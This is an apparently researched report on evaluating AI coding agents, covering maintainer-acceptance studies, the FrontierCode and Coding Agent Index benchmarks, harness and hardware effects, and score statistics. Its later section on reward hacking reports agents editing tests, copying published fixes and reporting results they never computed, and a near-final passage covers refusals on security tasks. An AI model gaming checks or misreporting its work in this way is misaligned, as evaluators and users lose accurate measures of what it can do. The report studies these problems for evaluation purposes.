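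In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that AI companies know about these problems and report the scores anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it mentioned evidence of memorisation in a note beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Companies also quote internal benchmarks that nobody else can inspect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but didn't describe what the benchmark contains or give results for other companies' models.

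Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that lists the flaws reviewers found, what the builders did about leaked solutions, and a second score for only the tasks known to be sound. OpenAI's audits don't meet this standard because the company published its conclusions without saying which tasks were broken, so outsiders can't calculate what the 80.3% on Pro would be on the sound tasks alone.

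DeepSWE has replaced Pro in at least one widely read index. Cognition, the company behind Devin, shows DeepSWE and another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, for comparison in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its own benchmark, which also grades whether maintainers would accept the code. Other new benchmarks concentrate on a particular weakness of the old ones:

| Benchmark | What is different | Result |
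|---|---|---|
| Senior SWE-Bench | Separate feature and bug tasks with short, natural instructions; an agent adapts the tests to each solution | – |
| SWE-Gate | 303 repairs that must also meet constraints from code reviews | 221 of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests broke a constraint |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 very long tasks | Agents solved fewer than 30% (June 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Ten tasks from companies' private code | Best agent solved 38.8% (September 2026) |

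*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) gave the agents the constraints in advance, so hidden requirements didn't cause the failures. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) and Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) show that agents that do very well on short public tasks can still fail most long or private ones. But Real-SWE's 38.8% comes from repeated attempts at only ten tasks that its builders chose.

Better tasks cost more to make, so the new benchmarks are much smaller and their results are less precise. On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of up to about eight points. Splitting the tasks evenly into five categories would leave about 23 in each and raise the margin to as much as 19 points. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 16 points on the full benchmark, but a gap that size within a single category could be due to chance.

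## Passing tests and being merged: METR's maintainer study and FrontierCode

Even if every test in a benchmark were sound, a maintainer might reject a change that passes, as in the search box example. METR has twice measured how often this happens. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark tries to grade every attempt as a maintainer would.

### Eighteen tasks and nothing ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on 18 issues from projects in METR's first randomised trial. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues without human help. METR then ran tests on the agent's code that it hadn't seen, which the developers had written for their own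 solutions.

One issue asked for a function that returns part of a text without splitting an emoji (a computer may store one emoji as several characters). The developer's 26 tests call the function with various texts and check the result. For instance, the first three characters of "hello" must be "hel". An agent could pass all 26 without writing documentation or tests of its own.

The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then checked 15 of its pull requests, each addressing a different issue, for five kinds of problem. They found none that a maintainer could merge as it was.

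| Problem | Pull requests that failed the tests (11) | Pull requests that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standards | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

In a sample of four, 75% is only three pull requests. But all 15 pull requests had at least three of the five problems. Except for the first problem, which tests are supposed to catch, the problems were about as common in pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed.

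The documentation result differs from the acceptance rates on GitHub, where documentation is among the work that maintainers accept most often from agents. But those pull requests are mainly about documentation, while here it was one of several requirements in a coding task, and both projects have strict rules about it.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The developers in METR's trial were slower with AI, even though both estimates are shorter than the 1.3 hours the original work took. The estimates cover only repairs, while the developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human solution, without asking the original developers.

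### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a tool that generates documentation) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

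Of the 296, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them for a separate check. In the main analysis, it counted every attempt that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a pull request, so their opinion of the author should have mattered less than in an ordinary review, although they may sometimes have guessed. They reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they were when each issue was open. They saw the same issue several times with different solutions, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

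METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had to do without the projects' automated checks, which don't run on such old versions, but they knew the code had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write any. The second exception favoured the agents, since even the four pull requests that passed the tests in the August study had too few tests of their own.

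### Correcting for strict reviewers

Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so a low acceptance rate for agents is hard to interpret without a human baseline. METR mixed in 47 human-written gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated the gold patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68%. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues, and maintainers accept 24 of its solutions:

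- gap before the adjustment: 60 − 24 = 36 points
- adjusted acceptance rate: 24 / 0.68 ≈ 35%
- gap after the adjustment: 60 − 35 = 25 points

The test score stays the same because all the gold patches pass the tests.

In the real data, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that maintainers accepted their solutions on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. So even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject about 42% of the solutions that passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

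The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 gold patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some gold patches, since those patches were already part of the project. If so, the baseline is too high and the gap is somewhat exaggerated.

The agents and the human developers also worked under different conditions. A human developer usually revises a pull request after comments, and the gold patches are the finished versions, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and says its results don't show a limit on what the agents can do.

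The study covers one harness and three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the newest model it includes is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It gives good evidence that test scores overstated how much of those models' work was ready to merge. The gap between test scores and mergeable work may be much smaller for current models, or it may be larger.

### What the maintainers objected to

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason: the code didn't solve the problem, it broke something else, or its quality was too low. METR describes how the pattern changed from one model to the next:

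- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more solutions that passed without really solving the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 had hardly more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But many attempts that would have failed the tests before now passed them, and maintainers rejected them only for their quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
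- GPT-5 was clearly worse at code quality than the Anthropic models.

Opus 4 improved a lot on tests but hardly at all in how much of its code a maintainer could merge. It was still the better model for someone willing to tidy up the code, because bad style is usually easier to fix than a wrong solution.

METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks, but the difference matters to anyone who uses a time horizon to decide which tasks to delegate.

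### Is the gap growing?

Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference could be chance. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether acceptance and test scores rose at different rates.

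The results for the individual projects are also inconsistent.

| Project | Test score minus adjusted acceptance | How much faster test scores rose, per year |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points | 21.4 points |
| pytest | 43.1 points | 23.7 points |

All three projects have a large gap. It seems to be closing in scikit-learn, but METR regards the trend as only weak evidence. The gap for pytest is more than twice as large as for scikit-learn, but pytest had a single reviewer, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was strict.

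### One bad test in 27, or one in six?

METR counts every failed attempt as a rejection, which assumes that the tests never fail a solution a maintainer would accept. It checked this assumption with the 31 failed pull requests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution for only one issue (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks from the same benchmark.

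Most of the difference arises because OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had trouble with. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

That is still more than four times METR's figure, and METR's sample should contain a larger share of flawed tasks than the whole benchmark, because it consists of failures. If an agent fails 42% of the 500 tasks, including all of the roughly 82 flawed ones, about 39% of its failures are on flawed tasks, which would be about ten in a sample of 27 issues.

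However, OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a good solution, while METR counted cases in which the tests had rejected a good solution written by an agent. If the tests demand a function name that the issue doesn't mention, and the agent's code is wrong anyway, the task is included in OpenAI's count but not in METR's.

METR's maintainers also had a higher standard for a good solution, accepting only about 39% of the AI solutions that passed the tests. If ten of the 27 issues had flawed tests, and the agents' code did what was requested in five of those ten, the maintainers would accept about two of the five at the same rate. It wouldn't be surprising if they accepted only one.

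Chance may also have contributed, since one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR didn't choose the 31 pull requests at random; they came from a pilot and a later check. They cover three projects, while OpenAI's best-known examples of flawed tests come from two others, Pylint and SymPy.

The assumption is therefore less reliable than it looks from METR's 3.7% figure, but it can't account for the whole 24-point gap. If maintainers would accept 3.7% of the attempts that failed the tests, the gap shrinks to about 22 points. If they would accept 19%, it shrinks to about 12.

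### How FrontierCode grades a change

METR needed maintainers to read each solution, which is too slow for testing every new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes Cognition's attempt to write the maintainers' judgement down once and apply it automatically. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent also gets the project's general rules for tests and style.

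| What FrontierCode checks | How |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Hidden tests |
| Does everything else still work, and does the code follow the formatting rules? | The project's own build and style checks |
| Would the agent's tests have caught the problem? | The agent's tests run on the unfixed code, where they must fail |
| Does the change stay within its scope? | Limits on which files may change and by how much |
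| Is the code well designed and readable? | A language model reads the change and applies the maintainer's written criteria |

The third check, which is unusual, requires the agent's test to fail on the old code. In the search box example, a useful test performs an empty search, which crashes the old code. A test that searches for "cat" would pass on the old code, which shows that it can't detect the crash. Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good test, because any test that calls a newly added function will also fail on the old code.

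Scope checks catch changes that the task didn't require. An agent may fix the crash and also rename variables in 20 other files, which gives the reviewer more to read and can cause new bugs. FrontierCode can count the files and lines changed, and it can also have a language model check that the agent changed only one particular function.

FrontierCode can have a language model adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so that good solutions aren't rejected for trivial reasons. Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grading, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grading accepts it. The check with a different correct solution should expose many narrow tests like those OpenAI found in the SWE-bench benchmarks.

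### Scoring one task

Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. The maintainer would refuse to merge code that fails a blocking criterion, and an attempt that fails even one scores zero. Non-blocking criteria, such as readability, only affect how high a passing attempt scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a passing attempt gets between 70% and 100% in version 2.0.

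One of the original tasks, for a C++ program, is to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the code. One blocking criterion is that every line of a multi-line warning must go through LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it only for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each multi-line warning.

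Here is how three attempts at such a task could score, with invented weights that give the non-blocking criteria 30 points in total.

| Attempt | Blocking criteria | Non-blocking criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes all | 20 of 30 points | 90% |
| B | Fails the one about long warnings | 30 of 30 points | 0% |
| C | Passes all | 0 of 30 points | 70% |

The average score is 53%, but two of the three attempts, or 67%, are mergeable. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge can therefore be higher than the FrontierCode 2.0 score, up to 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as high. For a model that scores 45.5%, for example, that share could be from 45.5% to 65%.

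### The scores, by subset and version

The first version had three sets of tasks: Extended (all 150), Main (the 100 hardest) and Diamond (the 50 hardest). Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every reasoning setting and reported the results from its best setting.

| Version 1.0, June 2026 | Extended | Main | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 34.3% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 16% | 3.8% |

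On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Agents did much better on the easier tasks, but the announcement puts the most emphasis on Diamond, which makes them look nearly useless. Because each set contains the next, we can calculate that Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. Even Kimi K2.6, which came far behind, scored about 79% on the easiest 50. Task difficulty affected scores much more than the choice between these two models.

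Version 1.1 kept the Main and Extended sets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run gets zero for looking up the solution, but not for ordinary internet use. The best score on Main rose from 34.3% in June to 54.6% by October, achieved by Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is inexact because the version changed, but the models had clearly improved.

In late October, Cognition released version 2.0 and published scores on both versions.

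| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points lower |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points lower |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points lower |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points lower |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points lower |
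| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points lower |

The scores fell because the tasks became harder. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks include more security and performance work and have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a bug report mentions one place in the code and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should find and fix both.

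The new version separates the models much better. The gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table grew from about 11 points to 28. But the new version has only 132 tasks, so a score near 45% has a margin of error of up to about seven points, and Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra may be due to chance.

### Who can check FrontierCode?

Cognition sells a coding agent, trains its own models and grades its competitors' models. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the new model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, less than a percentage point behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and at a much lower cost. Less than seven weeks later, Cognition published a score of 23.9% for the same model on version 2.0.

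That is some evidence that Cognition doesn't design its benchmark to favor its own products. Cognition also doesn't seem to have trained SWE-2 to do well on version 1.1 in particular. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. If the training had only helped with the peculiarities of the older tasks, the lead should have shrunk.

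Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't run the kind of audit that uncovered the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading accuracy over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as a lower rate of accepting wrong solutions and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. Outsiders can't check which description is right without access to the tasks.

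Epoch AI copies its version 1.1 scores from Cognition's data, so they aren't an independent check. It labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI products, runs version 2.0 itself, with three attempts per task and a language model it chose to judge code quality. This can show whether Cognition ran the models fairly, but not whether the criteria are sensible, because Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's tasks, tests and criteria.

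### Mergeability as a standard

Mergeability is closer to what most teams want from an agent than a test score is. It takes into account problems such as an extra copy of a search routine, missing documentation and edits to unrelated files, all of which take up someone's time later.

It also makes the grade depend on taste. Some maintainers would agree that the long warnings in the C++ task must all go through LOG_WARNING, while others would merge the change and fix those lines themselves. FrontierCode gives that attempt zero, the same as code that crashes. In ordinary work, the maintainer would leave a comment and the agent would probably correct the lines within minutes. A low score can therefore mean that the agent can't do the task or only that it needs one more round of review, which is a much smaller problem for a team.

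Reviewers also disagree about which changes to merge. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once merged, so without the adjustment, an agent whose code was as good as the gold patches would score only 68%. Lu and colleagues publish no such baseline for FrontierCode. They had each task's author write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores ranked them correctly. This tests whether the criteria match that author's judgement, but another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blocking criteria.

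METR points out that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more code. In its August study, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that readable code would become unnecessary once agents also make the later changes, because documentation and tests become more useful as a project grows, whoever works on it. If maintainers did relax their standards, agents' acceptance rates would rise without any improvement in the agents, and FrontierCode's fixed criteria would go out of date.

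Building the first 150 tasks to this standard took at least 6,000 hours of skilled work, at 40 hours each, or about three years for one person. By comparison, a program could collect thousands of tasks for SWE-bench. The extra effort makes sense for a company that will maintain its code for a decade. But a developer who builds a small website and discards it within a month may care only whether it works, and the ordinary test score could be the better guide for her.

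## The Coding Agent Index: comparing products

Cognition publishes its FrontierCode scores by model, but a developer has to choose a model and a harness together, such as an Anthropic model in Claude Code or an OpenAI model in Codex. Artificial Analysis has compared these combinations in its Coding Agent Index since May 2026. Version 2.1, from November 2026, averages scores from three benchmarks.

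| Part | Tasks | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes the code of an open-source project | A maintainer would merge the change |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes a job on the command line | The result passes the tests |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers a question about a repository | The answer meets every criterion |

Each agent attempts each of the 322 tasks three times. Artificial Analysis averages the attempts at each task, then the tasks in each part, then the three parts. Because the parts have equal weight but different sizes, one Terminal-Bench task affects the index twice as much as one FrontierCode task.

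Terminal-Bench tests agents on the command line, where people operate a computer by typing instructions. Epoch AI points out that the tasks don't list the steps, so the agent has to plan them. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration. They have names like "live-database-cutover", "payments-pipeline-fix" and "satb-audio-transcription", and some are very different from most developers' daily work.

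Scale AI's SWE-Atlas-QnA consists of questions that an agent can answer only by tracing how a project's code works. In the search box example, an agent might have to identify which routines run between a click on the search button and the crash. A language model checks each answer against about ten criteria, and the answer must meet all of them. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would pass only about 60% of the questions. An agent also fails if it changes the project's files, since its job is only to explain the code.

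On all three parts, an attempt scores zero if it exceeds the time limit or ends in an error or a refusal on safety grounds.

### Current results

In Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, Claude Code with Fable 5.2 leads Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra by five points. The table also includes Artificial Analysis' scores for OpenCode, an open-source harness, running GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

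| | Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | Codex, GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenCode, GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 58 | 53 | 40 |
| Code changes | 49 | 42 | 21 |
| Terminal work | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| Questions about a repository | 62 | 55 | 59 |

Claude Code's lead over Codex comes entirely from code changes and questions. OpenCode with GLM-5.3 is far behind on the index and scores half as much as Codex on code changes, but it does at least as well as Codex on questions. A team that mainly wants explanations of an old codebase might be just as happy with OpenCode.

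Two agents can also tie on the index while having different strengths. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* gave both Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol 67 on version 1.3 of the index. Codex was nine points ahead on DeepSWE, the code-writing part at the time, and three points ahead on Terminal-Bench, but Claude Code was 12 points ahead on questions.

### Cost and time

Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra costs a little over $5 per task in the current version of the index. Claude Code was more expensive in an earlier comparison, Arbisoft's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, which used the index's figures from early September. The average task cost $9.18 with Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and $4.72 with GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Fable 5.1 scored higher but used 7.1 million tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) per task, compared with 4.0 million for GPT-6 Astra.

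The $4.46 difference pays for less than three minutes of a developer who costs $100 an hour. If the better agent regularly spares her a round of corrections, it is cheaper overall. The index can't show whether it does, because it leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and reviewing results.

Artificial Analysis calculates costs from per-token prices, including the usual discount for text the provider has recently processed. Many developers pay for a subscription instead. Amplifying calculated that a $20 monthly Claude subscription cost about as much as four tasks at per-token prices, so a subscriber who runs 40 tasks a month within the plan's usage limits would pay far less than the index's estimate.

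Time per task includes everything from the model's reasoning to the commands it runs. In the first version of the index, Claude Code took 5.8 minutes per task with Opus 4.7 and 41.5 minutes with the open model Kimi K2.6, according to BestHub's *Which AI Coding Agent Reigns Supreme in 2026?*. The difference matters less to someone who leaves several agents running overnight than to someone waiting for the result.

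### Why each row names a model, a harness and settings

The index has separate rows for the same model with different amounts of reasoning, because each combination can score differently. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a replication by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how much scores can depend on the harness. CAIS ran models in Terminus-2, a bare harness that gives the model a command line and no other tools, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex.

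| Model | In Terminus-2 | In Codex | Reported by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by about six points when both run in the Terminus-2 harness, but GPT-5.4 leads by about four in the companies' own figures. The Terminus-2 result is better for comparing the models because the harness is the same. The Codex score is more useful to a customer who will use GPT-5.4 in Codex.

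The harness may not explain the whole reversal, because the companies used their own machines and settings, and CAIS prevented agents from looking up solutions in the project's history or on GitHub. But when CAIS ran GPT-5.4 nano with both harnesses itself, the model scored almost 15 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2.

### The same model in different harnesses

In earlier versions of the index, Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor's command-line version and OpenCode. A comparison with only one model can't show whether the harness that suits it also suits other models. The newer comparison uses two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum reasoning effort and mostly with each harness's default settings. In November, the index page still showed "Coming soon" in place of the results.

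*Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, used a similar design. It compared Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a smaller open-source harness, on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, using two open models on rented hardware.

| Harness | Qwen3.8-27B: solved | Cost of all 64 tasks | GLM-5.3-Flash: solved | Cost of all 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33 | $10.26 | 32 | $45 |
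| Codex | 31 | $9 | 33 | $22.80 |
| Pi | 28 | $10.16 | 32 | $45 |

The success rates are close, especially for GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, Codex finished in half the time, which halved the hardware cost. With Qwen, Codex saved only about a dollar.

Pi's figures are flattering because imec left out the runs in which one or two of Pi's agents got stuck and produced gibberish until they reached a four-hour limit. imec assumed that a fix was on its way. Leaving those runs out makes sense for comparing how the harnesses normally work, but a customer would have had to pay for the stuck agents too.

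Other experiments also found larger differences in cost than in success. Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight points for the same model, but one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. The startup Runta tried 22 harness configurations with five open models. For the same model, the most expensive configuration cost 1.8 to 5 times as much per task as the cheapest, according to KIberblick's *Welcher Coding-Agent passt zu welchem Modell?* (2026). The best-value configuration depended on the model.

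*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested two models on 80 private tasks and found no statistically significant difference between each company's own harness and a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. The Opus data would also fit a ten-point disadvantage or a 7.5-point advantage for Anthropic's harness.

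The average for Opus may hide a difference between kinds of task. Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on the 61 tasks from repositories and almost 24 points better on the 19 from programming contests. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and says a new experiment is needed to confirm the difference. If it is confirmed, developers should choose a harness by the kind of task as well as by the model.

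Success rates are not always similar. In Snorkel AI's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro solved 73.9% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 65.8% in Google's own Gemini CLI. The small experiments could also have failed to detect real differences of several percentage points.

### Machines and time limits

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. *Terminal-Bench* tasks may require the agent to install large packages or run demanding programs, and the machine may run out of memory before the agent finishes.

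Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which the company ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources. The score rose by six points between the strictest setting, which allowed exactly the recommended amount for each task, and the setting with no limit. That is more than the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

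Raising the resources to three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose because the agents could use methods that had been impossible before. One task, for example, involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. As machines get larger, the advantage therefore shifts from agents that use few resources to agents that make good use of heavy tools.

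On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under three points unless the agents ran under the same documented conditions.

An agent can run out of time after it has already solved the task. In Arjmandi's experiment, 81 runs reached the time limit, and 22 of them had already produced a correct solution. If an index scores every such run as zero, an agent that solved the problem and kept checking its work gets the same score as one that made no progress. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an eight-hour limit for every task and computing resources adjusted by Anthropic's method, so the best models now rarely run out of time. CAIS, by comparison, allowed 100 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Pro.

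### How large a lead has to be

Even on identical machines, a benchmark includes only some of the tasks it could have included, and another selection would give a different score. Suppose an agent attempts 113 tasks once each, as many as DeepSWE has, and solves 70%. If we treat them as a random sample of similar work, the standard error is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 113) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The agent's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 62% to 78%. If two agents score 56% and 54% on samples of this size, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so we can't tell which agent is better.

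To separate two agents that are five points apart near 60%, we need many more tasks. If each agent gets its own random sample, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The number of tasks for each agent is then:

1.96² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 740

Even this gives only about a 50% chance of detecting a true five-point gap, because the observed gap will be smaller than the true one about half the time. An 80% chance would take about 1,500 tasks per agent.

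It helps to run both agents on the same tasks. An unusually easy selection then raises both scores, and only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose that agent A alone solves 12.5% of the tasks and agent B alone solves 7.5%. The gap is still five points, but the required number of tasks falls to:

1.96² × (0.2 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 300

The more similar the two agents' successes are, the fewer tasks we need.

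Repeating attempts at the same tasks reduces the standard error of an agent's score much less than adding new tasks does. The table shows the standard error for a hypothetical agent that always solves a third of all tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. GPT-5 performs much like this on METR's tasks of about two hours.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Standard error |
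|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |

More attempts give a more accurate score for the same 100 tasks, but those tasks may still be easier or harder than the work a developer has in mind. Specific Labs' Real-SWE is an extreme case because its 640 runs, 80 for each of eight agents, all used the same ten tasks. Replacing one task that an agent always solves with one it always fails would lower that agent's score by ten points.

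Repeated attempts protect against lucky runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A company that ran the benchmark several times and published only its best score could gain a few points.

With three attempts per task and the same pattern of success as in the table, the standard error of a score on the Coding Agent Index is roughly 2.5 points. If the samples were independent, Claude Code's five-point lead over Codex would be about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. That standard error is smaller because both agents attempted the same tasks. If this halves the variance of the difference, the lead is about twice its standard error, which is borderline statistically significant. Both agents' leads over OpenCode with GLM-5.3 are too large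 to be due to chance.

### Agents that look up the answer

Agents sometimes pass a task without showing the ability it is meant to test, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent could edit the tests or download a published solution. Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions are public, so an agent with internet access may be able to find them.

After an attempt passes a Terminal-Bench test, a Claude model reads the complete record of what the agent did. The attempt scores zero if the agent tampered with the grading, copied the solution or reported a result it never computed. Agents may install packages and read documentation. An attempt also counts if the agent searched for the solution, didn't find it and solved the task itself. Artificial Analysis publishes the Claude model's instructions, so others can at least check the rules.

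On FrontierCode, a program first searches the record for clear violations, such as opening the pull request that contains the original solution. These immediately score zero. A Claude model decides less certain cases, such as downloading files from a copy of the repository. Because the two benchmarks use different checks, Artificial Analysis advises against comparing their rates of reward hacking.

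These rules can change a score substantially. Cursor examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the agent had looked up the fix in 63% of them. When Cursor hid the projects' history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The agent had apparently looked up many answers that it could have worked out. Looked-up answers earned about 55 of its 87 points, but blocking lookups lowered the score by only 14. If Cursor had allowed lookups and scored them as zero, as the index does, Opus 4.8 would have got about 32%. An agent that gets a zero for reward hacking broke the rules, but it may still have been able to do the task. In ordinary work, a developer might be glad for an agent to find and use an existing fix.

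### Refusals and substitute models

Some of the index's tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and AI companies often block such requests because criminals make them too. If the model refuses and the attempt ends, the score is zero. If the company's safety filter stops the attempt, Artificial Analysis runs it again up to ten times and gives a zero only if the filter blocks every run.

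Repeating blocked runs can hide a serious problem. Suppose a filter blocks half of all runs at random. The chance that it blocks the first run and all ten repeats is 0.5¹¹, or less than 0.1%, so the score would barely drop. The published refusal rate would also stay near zero, because it leaves out blocked runs that a later run replaced. But a developer with the same task would have to restart about half of their runs.

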